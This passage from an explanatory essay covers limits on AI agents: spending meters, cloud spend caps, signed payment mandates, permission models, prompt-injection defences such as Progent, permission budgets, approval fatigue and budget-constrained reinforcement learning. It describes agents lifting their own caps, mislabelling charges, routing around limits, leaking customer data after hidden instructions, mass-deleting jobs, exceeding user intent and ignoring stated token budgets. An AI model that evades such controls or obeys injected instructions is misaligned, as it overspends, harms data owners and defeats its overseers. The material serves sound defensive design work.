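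Ye and Tan keep the budgets in R separate. The run ends as soon as c<sub>i</sub> ≥ b<sub>i</sub> for any resource i, where c<sub>i</sub> is the amount the agent has used and b<sub>i</sub> is the budget for that resource. A research agent that has used its full budget of 2 million tokens must stop even if it has spent only $10 of its $50.

One way to measure how close an agent is to being cut off is to take the largest fraction it has used of any budget, including time. If a research agent has used 20% of its money, 50% of its time and 90% of its tokens, its overall figure is 90%. A simple program could warn the agent when this figure passes 80%.

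Human contracts are often enforced through penalties, but an AI agent may exist for only one task, so nobody can penalise it later. Ye and Tan therefore have the monitor halt the agent. They assign responsibility to the orchestrator, the agent or program that divided up the budget, and keep a record for later review.

### Dividing $50 among three sub-agents

Like *Concordat*, which takes a sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's, Ye and Tan's framework keeps agents from spending the same money twice. Its conservation law requires the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's:

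b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> + … + b<sub>n</sub> ≤ B

They also recommend holding back a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and unexpected costs. With a 10% reserve, the research agent keeps $5 of its $50 and divides the other $45 among its three sub-agents. It could give each one $15 if it didn't know which job was hardest. If it expects searching, analysis and writing to need effort in the ratio 4:3:2, it gives them $20, $15 and $10.

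| Sub-agent | Budget | Spent so far | Unspent on finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| Analyst | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| Writer | $10 | Not yet started | |
| Reserve | $5 | | |

When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent money returns to a shared pool. After the searcher and the analyst have finished, the pool holds the $5 reserve and the searcher's unspent $8. The writer has its own $10 and could receive up to $13 more. Even if it spent all $23, total spending would be $12 + $15 + $23 = $50.

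The same law applies at every level, so the searcher could divide its $20 among helpers but could not give them a total of $25. Ye and Tan also let sub-agents request their own budgets, with caps to keep them from claiming too much.

The law limits what an agent hands out. To limit what the sub-agents spend, the system needs two inequalities:

total spent ≤ total allocated ≤ B

The conservation law provides the second. The first holds only if a meter stops each sub-agent at its own budget.

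### What the Agent Contracts experiments found

Ye and Tan tested iterative work on 70 programming problems, running each problem once with a contract and once without. One agent wrote code, and another ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for changes.

| Average per problem | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds of revision | 3.00 | 1.71 |
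| Calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Success rate | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract was associated with a 90% fall in token use and far less variation in token use between runs. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from the token budget, because agents with a contract were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six and received prompts that told them how much budget they had left.

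Going by the reported figures, the 50,000-token limit never stopped a run. Runs with a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, with a variance of 10.1 million (a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens), so none of the 70 runs can have used more than about 30,000. The saving must have come from something else, such as the prompts or the limit on rounds.

Tokens per round also fell, from about 11,500 to about 2,000. The cap on rounds could explain some of this fall, because later rounds may be longer as the agents have more history to read. The prompts probably explain some of it too. If they do, the experiment is partly evidence about a soft limit, although Ye and Tan present it as a test of governing runaway agents.

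The success rates correspond to 42 solved problems without a contract and 37 with one. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show that performance was equal. A rough 95% interval for the contract's effect on the success rate, calculated from the p-value, runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16. A company might still prefer the contract, since each solved problem took about 6,500 tokens with it and 58,000 without it. Whether the saving is worth solving five fewer problems depends on the value of those solutions.

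In the second experiment, one agent gathered material on each of 50 topics, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report. Ye and Tan found no violations of the conservation law in the 50 runs with contracts. However, their software enforced the law when it allocated the budgets, by checking that the sub-agents' shares fitted within the total. The absence of violations therefore shows that the allocation code worked, but gives little evidence about whether the agents kept to their shares.

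In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as successful enforcement, and it did end a runaway process, but the agent still exceeded its limit by 40%. The experiment's total budget was 100,000 tokens, so even a 15% reserve (15,000 tokens) would not have covered the extra 16,000.

The contracts also made the quality of the research reports more consistent. The standard deviation of the quality scores was 1.75 with contracts and 9.07 without, but much of that difference came from one very bad run without a contract. When Ye and Tan excluded that run, the variance with contracts was lower by a factor of only 1.4.

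### How spending overshoots a limit

The 56,000-token run was possible because the monitor checked only between actions. Providers generally report a call's token use after the call has finished. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their monitor therefore can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget, though it can block later calls.

Overshoot grows when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the research agent has spent $49.99 of its $50 and starts 20 calls, each costing up to $2. A meter that counts only completed spending still shows the agent under its limit and allows all 20 calls. Total spending can then reach $89.99. In general, n simultaneous calls costing up to m each can exceed the limit by almost n × m.

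Reserving each call's maximum cost beforehand prevents this overshoot. The meter lets a call start only if

money spent + money reserved + m ≤ B

Suppose a meter enforces a $50 limit by reserving $2 for each call before it starts. Once $49.99 has been spent, no call can start. If only $30 has been spent and twenty calls are waiting, ten can start and the other ten must wait. If the first ten turn out to cost $0.40 each, total spending rises to $34, the meter releases the unused $16, and another eight calls can start.

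The meter has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both see the same last $2 and reserve it. Khan tested sub-agents that shared a budget without this protection, and they overspent in all 30 runs. They did not overspend in any run with the three designs that protected the budget. One of these designs was an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent change the balance at a time.

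Khan's own design is meant to prevent programmers from making the mistake. It uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value at most once. When an agent hands $15 to a sub-agent, it gives up that part of the budget, and code that copies the $15 or spends it again won't compile. This is useful because 11 of the catalogued cases involved sub-agents competing for a shared budget. But when a single agent worked alone, a four-line counter prevented overspending just as well. The design also protects only the budget inside the program, so it can't control calls that the agent makes by some other route.

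Reservation leaves money idle. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, though the median was 2.5 times. At the average rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve about $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The idle money may matter more to a company that pays its provider in advance than to one that pays afterwards, which loses little by reserving too much.

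Reservation also depends on knowing the most a call can cost. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for the tokens it uses. Khan notes that a cap on output length doesn't limit hidden reasoning, so a call to one of these models could cost more than the meter reserved. For these models, he recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit and the meter as a backup. This exception is significant because many people use reasoning models for long and difficult tasks.

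The meter also depends on the provider's report of what the agent used, so an error in the report makes the meter wrong too. Khan found no overshoot in 382 sessions with real providers, but that result concerns reported spending. A provider may also leave out the final count when someone cancels an answer partway through.

### Spending caps from cloud providers

Google launched its cloud spending limits before Amazon did. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a public preview of spend caps on 28 July. A customer sets a monthly amount for one service in one project, and Google blocks new use of that service when spending passes that amount.

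Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that can be capped, two that provide AI models and tools and two that run customers' code. A cap on one doesn't limit the others. Google estimates costs from list prices so that it can enforce a cap before the final bill is ready, but there is still some delay, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. Google also lets calls already in progress finish and charges for them. Storage and other persistent resources stay active and keep costing money.

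Nambi says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes, but an agent that works quickly can still spend a lot in that time. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, an earlier cap for users of Google's Gemini models had a delay of about 10 minutes. PPC Land also reports that one developer's charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a 10-minute delay would let spending exceed a $50 limit by $100. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, but a customer whose charges rose this fast would need a much larger margin.

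AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September, according to Willison. Each limit covers a whole project, and AWS pauses the project's resources when its monthly spending reaches the limit. Customers can set limits on up to 10 projects, but AWS has so far released the feature only to a limited number of customers.

The minimum AWS limit is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of what the project will probably spend that month, whichever is higher. The estimate accounts for resources that are already running, so if the research agent had already started many machines, the company might be unable to set a $50 limit until it shut some down. It would do better to set the limit before the agent begins.

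Pausing everything can also cause data loss, because AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer takes no action for 90 days. Customers can choose controls that act before the project reaches its limit, including one that pauses the most expensive resources about four days ahead. That control covers five services, and the effect of a pause varies between them. A stopped database still incurs storage charges. To stop the charges for one type of custom AI model, AWS has to delete the reserved capacity, which also deletes the trained model.

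Someone must be able to raise or remove these limits, and the company should make sure it isn't the agent. AWS lets only project owners manage a spend limit. Google requires a particular permission, which can cover a single project. An agent that runs with its owner's credentials could lift its own cap. On Google Cloud, a lifted cap won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount, so a manager who lifts it to finish one job may leave the agent without a limit for weeks.

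A company can also set limits at a gateway, a service that receives all the company's calls to AI models and forwards them to the providers. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, added spending limits to its AI gateway in June. The gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and keeps a running total in dollars. By default it blocks further requests at the limit, but a customer can have it switch to a cheaper model instead. Switching keeps work going, but total spending then has no upper bound unless the cheaper model has its own limit.

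A gateway can set separate limits for each user, team or application, but it has to identify who is making each request. The basic version of Cloudflare's gateway accepts whatever label the application sends. If the research agent can write its own labels, it could charge its requests to the marketing department. Cloudflare is testing a version that checks identities and can give each agent its own named credentials, which would make this much harder.

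### Signed price ceilings for payments

A limit on cloud bills doesn't restrict what an agent buys from shops, such as shoes, tickets or data sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers these purchases. The user signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards (PYMNTS, *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*).

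AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user won't be there to approve the purchase, so they sign an "open" mandate with these conditions beforehand. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both. The organisation that supplies the payment details releases them only after checking that the purchase meets the user's conditions. The merchant checks a matching mandate for the goods.

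AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires participants to run the checks in ordinary, predictable code, even if they use a language model for other work. The agent can't raise the spending limit by persuading a merchant's chatbot, because it can't produce the user's signature on a different amount.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two limits on money, an "amount range" that caps each payment and a "budget" that caps their total. Suppose the company lets the research agent buy data repeatedly and sets an amount range of up to $50. The agent could make ten $50 purchases and spend $500 in total. A $50 budget would prevent this, because the verifier adds each new payment to the earlier ones and refuses it if the sum exceeds $50. The verifier therefore has to keep an accurate running total, as any other meter does.

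Ambiguity about units could also undermine a signed limit. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Another example uses 20000 to mean $200. Software that treated 20000 as dollars would permit a payment of $20,000.

AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, to keep it from approving several purchases under the same mandate. But the agent may not follow this rule, and only a verifier that remembers earlier uses could reliably catch a violation. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation between agents, so it doesn't define how the research agent could divide a $50 mandate among its three sub-agents.

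### What a meter cannot see

All of these controls count only what passes through them. *Agent libOS* notes that a refusal by its own checks shows that the system blocked one action, not that the agent had no other way to achieve the same effect.

An agent may be able to get around a cap without leaving its usual provider. AWS customers can cap one project and leave another uncapped, so an agent with access to the second can keep spending there. If a Google Cloud customer caps the Gemini service, the agent might still rent an ordinary virtual machine, which isn't among the four services eligible for a cap, and run a different model on it. A gateway doesn't count calls that go straight to a provider, and an AP2 mandate has no effect at a shop that accepts an ordinary card number without checking the mandate.

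The company would at least get a bill for most of this spending, but not for a free trial or for work the agent ran on somebody else's machine with a stolen password. To close this gap, the company has to control which accounts, passwords and outside services the agent can reach. These are permissions, and metering tokens or dollars does not limit them.

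## Can permissions be limited in the same way?

A meter can limit the research agent's spending because each dollar spent leaves the agent with less money, but the agent doesn't lose a permission by using or copying it. The number of permissions an agent holds is also a poor guide to the harm it could do, since ten permissions to read public web pages are less dangerous than one to change the company's bank details.

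Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the research agent's database contains customer records, and the company now lets the agent send email so that it can question industry experts. The agent can now send the customer list to anyone, which it could not easily do without email and could not do at all without the database. It might do this because of a hidden instruction on a web page, or it might offer the list to a supplier in exchange for more data than $50 would buy. The meter would record a few thousand tokens and no unusual spending.

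Permissions can't be added up like money. Two budgets of $50 always total $100, but someone has to work out what each combination of permissions allows. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

### Can a right reach someone who shouldn't have it?

Agents and people can also pass permissions on, so a list of who has access now doesn't show who could get it later. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) illustrate this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* by asking whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file in any way. To answer that, you have to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

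Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. They describe a system by an access matrix, which has a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object (something to protect). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. Subjects count as objects too, though this small example leaves out their columns:

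| | Customer database | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | own, read | read |
| Research agent | read | own, read, write |
| Helper | none | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of simple operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

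A command "leaks" a right if it puts that right in a cell that didn't contain it before. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects before checking safety, since an owner who can share a file would otherwise make almost any system unsafe. In the example, the company would remove the manager and check whether the agent and its helper could spread the right to read the database by themselves.

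Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They showed that a suitable set of commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the next. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary matrix is safe.

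This doesn't mean that a company can never prove that its own agent is safe. As Harrison and colleagues point out, the theorem rules out one method that works for all systems, but leaves room for proofs about particular systems or restricted types of system. They give an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one operation, though they consider these too limited to be realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in its analysis of how hard this restricted case is. Neither overturns the main theorem.)

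An algorithm can also, in principle, answer the question if no command can create anything, because the matrix then has only finitely many possible states to check. Real computers are finite, so this applies to them. But Harrison and colleagues show that even in this version, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

Simpler rules help much more. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) presented the take-grant model in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. In this model, the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. The model represents subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them. If the research agent has the "take" right over its helper, it can take any right the helper has. If it has the "grant" right, it can give the helper any right of its own. Two further rules let subjects create new objects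 and remove rights.

Suppose the research agent can take rights from its helper, the helper can take rights from a backup program, and the backup program can read the payroll. The agent takes the helper's "take" right over the backup program, then uses it to take the right to read the payroll. The agent can now read the payroll, although nobody gave it that access. An algorithm can find a chain like this quickly, even though subjects can create any number of new objects.

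The take-grant model is easier to analyse because its rules are fixed, whereas Harrison and colleagues let the designer write any commands of the permitted form. A company that wants to know where its agents' permissions could end up should therefore use a few simple rules for passing them on, even if more flexible rules would be more convenient.

But neither analysis covers the research agent's email. If the agent sends the customer list to a competitor, the competitor gets the information but still has no right to read the database, so the matrix hasn't changed. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after its release "putting strings on information", and reported that systems with such controls were rare and incomplete. One system they describe gave every output the highest secrecy label of anything the program had read. A similar rule would stop the research agent from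 emailing outsiders once it had read the customer database, but it would also block a harmless question to an outside expert.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual way to reduce dangerous combinations is to grant fewer permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Cutting the agent's permissions from 20 to 5 reduces the number of possible pairs of permissions from 190 to 10. The company could also narrow the permissions, for example by letting the agent email only its manager, who could forward questions to experts.

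Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because an agent's steps aren't set in advance. The company has to guess which permissions the agent will need, and it may grant too few, so that the agent gets stuck, or more than the agent needs.

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still be tricked into using them for someone who doesn't have them. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise its user's recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The stranger can't read the inbox, but can get the agent to send it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy named this problem the "confused deputy". Checking only whether the agent may send email won't catch it, because the agent does have that permission.

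One remedy is capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that each give access to a particular object. If the agent could forward the inbox only with a ticket supplied by whoever made the request, the stranger's request would fail. This is hard to arrange with a language model, which often holds all its tickets at once and reads instructions from its user and from strangers in the same stream of text.

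Capabilities can also limit what an agent hands to its helpers, if the system lets the agent remove rights from a ticket before passing it on but never add any. For a parent agent and its helper, the rule is

A(helper) ⊆ A(parent)

where A is the set of operations each may perform. This resembles the rule that sub-agents' budgets must add up to no more than their parent's, but it is weaker. Three sub-agents can't each receive the whole $50, whereas all three can receive every permission the parent has.

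The rule also doesn't prevent dangerous combinations of permissions. The research agent could let one helper read the customer database and another send email, and each would have fewer permissions than its parent. If the two helpers can exchange messages, they can still work together to email out the customer list.

### Delegated credentials and rules for tool calls

A narrow permission is useful only if the service receiving a request can recognise that permission. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that a user sign a digital "delegation token" for an agent. The token identifies the user and the agent, and can specify what the agent may do and when its authority expires. A service can then refuse requests outside those limits, which it couldn't do if the agent logged in as the user. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID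 Connect, two standards for granting access to accounts and verifying identity.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular folder. They recommend building on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce read-only access to a folder but can't easily tell whether an action is part of drafting a report. A language model could translate a user's plain instructions into exact rules for the user to check. South and colleagues leave testing this translation to later work, so they offer a design rather than evidence that delegation works safely.

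Progent applies limits to individual tool calls. Its policy for the research agent might allow database queries only on the sales table and emails only to the manager. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrustworthy, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

A separate program that checks logical formulas then determines whether the proposed policy would allow any call that the current one blocks. If it wouldn't, Progent makes the change automatically. If it would, a person or an automatic setting must approve the change before the agent's permissions can expand.

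Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads.

| Protection on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

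On ASB, another set of tests, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents still completed about as many of their ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, Progent also did better than a method that allowed or removed whole tools, because allowing email to one address is safer than allowing all email and more useful than allowing none.

The main tests approved every expansion of permissions automatically, so these large improvements came from the policies that the language model wrote. The improvements aren't evidence for the rule that permissions can't expand without approval. *Progent*'s guarantee depends on someone refusing bad expansions, although only 6% of updates on AgentDojo required a decision.

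Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which people can easily get wrong when writing them by hand.

The tests also involved outsiders trying to trick an agent, not an agent trying to gain more permissions for itself. When Progent blocks a call, by default it returns the reason and a request to try other tools or arguments. This helps an honest agent finish its job, but it would also help an agent looking for a gap in the rules.

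### Budgets for permissions

One way to limit a permission by quantity is to make it run out with use. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks each transaction against a per-transaction limit and a total limit. It reserves the amount before issuing a credential that works only once. An agent with a general right to buy data therefore still needs a new credential for each purchase.

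In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), Sachin Malhotra, who works on software infrastructure at Anthropic, proposes budgets for actions that don't involve money. The "token" in the title is an access credential. He describes an agent that was supposed to delete unneeded computing jobs. A step in its selection process returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the agent selected every job. It deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. The agent was using Malhotra's own credential, which permitted all of these deletions.

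Taking away the agent's permission to delete would have prevented this, but then a person would have to carry out every legitimate deletion. Malhotra would instead ask how much the agent can do, how quickly, whether it can undo the result and who will notice. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour for each type of resource and each section of the system. Only people can override the cap, and only in exceptional cases.

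With a cap of, say, 20 deletions an hour, the same mistake would have taken about nine hours to delete 200 jobs. The cap would have to count jobs rather than commands, because a single command could match all 200. Like any flow limit, it helps only if someone notices the deletions. Malhotra therefore recommends alerts when an agent's total activity is unusual, even if each action looks reasonable.

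Whether the agent may take an action alone depends on whether the action can be reversed. Malhotra would let an agent switch on a new feature for internal testers, because the agent can switch it off again, but would require a separate production credential to release the feature to customers. A deleted job may be impossible to restore, so deletions beyond the cap should need another person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommended requiring two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could cause harm.

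He also considers whether a mistake would be visible. His team's agent may turn a skipped software test back on, because the test will visibly fail if that was a mistake, but it may not skip a test, because that could hide a fault.

Like spending limits at a gateway, these budgets fail if an agent can choose its own name. Malhotra's team therefore assigns each agent's identity from outside the agent, and any jobs the agent starts inherit it. His examples make a good case for permission budgets, but he doesn't compare the number or cost of accidents with and without them.

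### Approval wears out

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person examines the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. The company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

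An approval rate of 97% shows that prompts rarely stop the agent, but not how many of the approved commands users should have refused. If 97% of the requests were safe and useful, a careful user would approve 97% of them, so the rate doesn't show that users approve carelessly.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a programming session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

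The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people reviewing prompts less carefully as they see more of them, though testers who had seen many prompts may also have differed from those who had seen few. But even early on, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Testers also had less to lose in a test environment than someone working on their own files. Anthropic published these results about its own product while explaining why it was replacing most prompts with automatic checks, so independent replication would be valuable.

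Users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue, and in the same experiment Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. However, in an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic cautioned at the time that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of important systems. Because a classifier sometimes misjudges actions, it can't guarantee a limit as a fixed rule can.

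The company could also require approval for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently give plans more thought. A manager who gets three important requests a day is more likely to read them than one who gets 300 minor ones.

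### Which permissions can have a quantity?

A cap works well when each use does limited harm and the harm adds up, but some permissions can do most of their damage in a single use.

| Permission | A possible quantity | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Make payments | $50 in total | The agent buys the wrong thing |
| Delete computing jobs | 20 an hour | The agent deletes 480 in a day |
| Read customer records | 100 a day | The agent reads 36,500 in a year |
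| Send email to anyone | 20 a day | One email contains the whole customer list |
| Read an administrator's password | None that helps | One reading gives lasting access |
| Change its own permissions or limits | None that helps | One change removes the other limits |

Payments are the easiest to cap, because the company already measures the possible loss in dollars. A cap on deletions also works if the agent can delete only ordinary jobs. But if a job holds the only copy of a year's work, a cap of 20 deletions an hour is far too high, and the company should withhold permission to delete that job.

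The company has to limit the right thing. Capping an agent at twenty emails a day would prevent a flood of spam, but it wouldn't protect the customer list, because a single email could leak all of it. Restricting who the agent can email would protect the list better, but that limits what the agent is permitted to do rather than how often it can do it.

The company can set an expiry time on any permission, including permission to read a password, but the agent may copy the password before the permission expires. To end the agent's access, the company would also have to change the password. For reading the password and changing the agent's own limits, the practical choice is to withhold permission or have a person approve each use.

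## Does a trained agent keep to a limit it is told about?

A company can't withhold every useful permission, and a meter that cuts an agent off halfway through a job wastes the resources the agent has already used. It would be better if the agent planned its work to fit the limit and stopped by itself. Several groups have tried to get models to do this. One measure of success is natural compliance, the share of runs that end within the stated budget when nothing cuts them off.

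### Budgets in the prompt

The easiest method is to write the budget in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a word problem about how many hours someone's after-work activities would take.

| Instruction | Length of the answer |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | 258 tokens |
| Think step by step, in less than 50 tokens | 86 tokens |
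| Think step by step, in less than 10 tokens | 157 tokens |

The model exceeded both budgets, and it wrote nearly twice as much under the tighter one. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and attribute it to the model ignoring a limit it can't meet and going back to reasoning at length. This is plausible, because the model got the answer wrong when it replied directly in 15 tokens, so 10 tokens were probably too few. A company that cuts a stated budget too far can therefore end up with a higher bill.

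Stating a realistic token budget in the prompt works well for making a model's answers shorter. Han and colleagues had the model estimate how many tokens each problem needed, then put that estimate in the prompt. Token use fell by 67% on average, while accuracy fell by less than 3%. However, Ye and Tan cite the same study as evidence that a prompt can't enforce a strict limit.

Tighter budgets also made models substantially less accurate when *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six newer reasoning models with budgets from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Models that used fewer tokens when they had no limit tended to lose less accuracy.

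Agents can also use too little of a budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that search the web to answer hard questions. Each agent had one budget for searches and an equal one for opening pages, and the software stopped it when either ran out. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Budget for each tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
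|---|---|---|---|
| 10, balance not shown | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 100, balance not shown | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10, balance shown | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The tenfold larger budget helped little because the agent left most of it unspent. It tended to stop early because it thought it had found the answer or was stuck. Showing the agent its balance after each tool call helped about as much as the larger budget. It also made the agent spend more of a budget of 10 than it did without the display, perhaps because the display included an instruction to make the best use of its resources. The agent may therefore have treated the budget partly as a target. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped at the limit by itself, because the software always stopped it.

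### How a limit enters training

Reinforcement learning can train a model to take its budget into account. The model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

They usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. Its reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and that action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a budget, d. The aim is to find the policy that solves

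maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward in a run, C is the total cost, and E is the average over runs.

A common way to handle the constraint is to put a price, λ, on cost. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises the following expression, called the Lagrangian, and for the price λ ≥ 0 that minimises it:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

If the average cost is $120 and the budget is $100, training raises the price and the policy spends less. If the average cost is $80, training lowers the price. The designer can therefore set the budget directly, whereas with a fixed price they would have to find out by trial and error how much the agent would spend.

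The weakness of this method is that only the average has to fit the budget. Suppose a company sets a budget of $100 per task, and a policy spends $10 on nine tasks in ten and $910 on the tenth:

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $910 = $100

This policy satisfies the constraint exactly, so the price doesn't need to rise. It may be the best policy available if the tenth task is hard and extra money helps a great deal. A company that cares only about its monthly bill might be happy with it. But if the company meant $100 as a limit on each task, the agent breaks that limit on one task in ten, by a factor of nine.

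*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) found similar behaviour in a simulation where a policy had to balance a double pendulum while keeping a running safety cost within a budget. Two standard methods of constrained training produced policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The policies met the budget on average, but the cost varied widely between runs, and some runs went well over the budget.

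### Adding the remaining budget to the state

One remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can take it into account at every step. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) use this idea in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* to train one policy for a range of budgets. In an ordinary constrained process, the designer has to choose the budget before training and can't change it afterwards.

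Their budgeted Markov decision process still limits only the expected cost. When the budget falls between the costs of two good options, the policy chooses between them at random. If the budget is $50 and the options cost $20 and $80, it would choose each half the time. The expected cost is $50, but half of the runs cost $80.

Sootla and colleagues set a stricter requirement. In the version they tested, the remaining budget z starts at d and falls by the cost c of each action:

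z<sub>0</sub> = d, and z<sub>t+1</sub> = z<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>

The policy receives its ordinary score while z is at least 0, and an infinitely bad score once z is negative. An action with even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinitely bad expected score, so the best policy avoids it and keeps to the budget with probability 1 ("almost surely"). This rules out both the $910 task and the random choice between $20 and $80.

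Sootla and colleagues used a large finite penalty because a computer can't train an agent with an infinite one. For the double pendulum, the penalty was 200 points, while an ordinary step lost the agent between 0 and 1. A finite penalty makes a small risk worth taking. If overspending loses 200 points and a risky action gains 1 point, the action is worth taking whenever the chance of overspending is below 0.5%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 or more produced additional outlying runs, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

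With the finite penalty, the policies stayed within budget in every test run on a simpler task, a single pendulum. A few runs still went over budget when a policy had to steer a simulated robot around a hazard. Most policies were tested in 100 runs, and 100 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. "Almost surely" is therefore a more accurate description of the ideal solution than of a trained policy.

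Showing the policy its remaining budget also helped it use that budget well. When Sootla and colleagues hid this information from the double-pendulum policy, the policy stayed far below the limit and did much worse at its task.

### Training language models to budget

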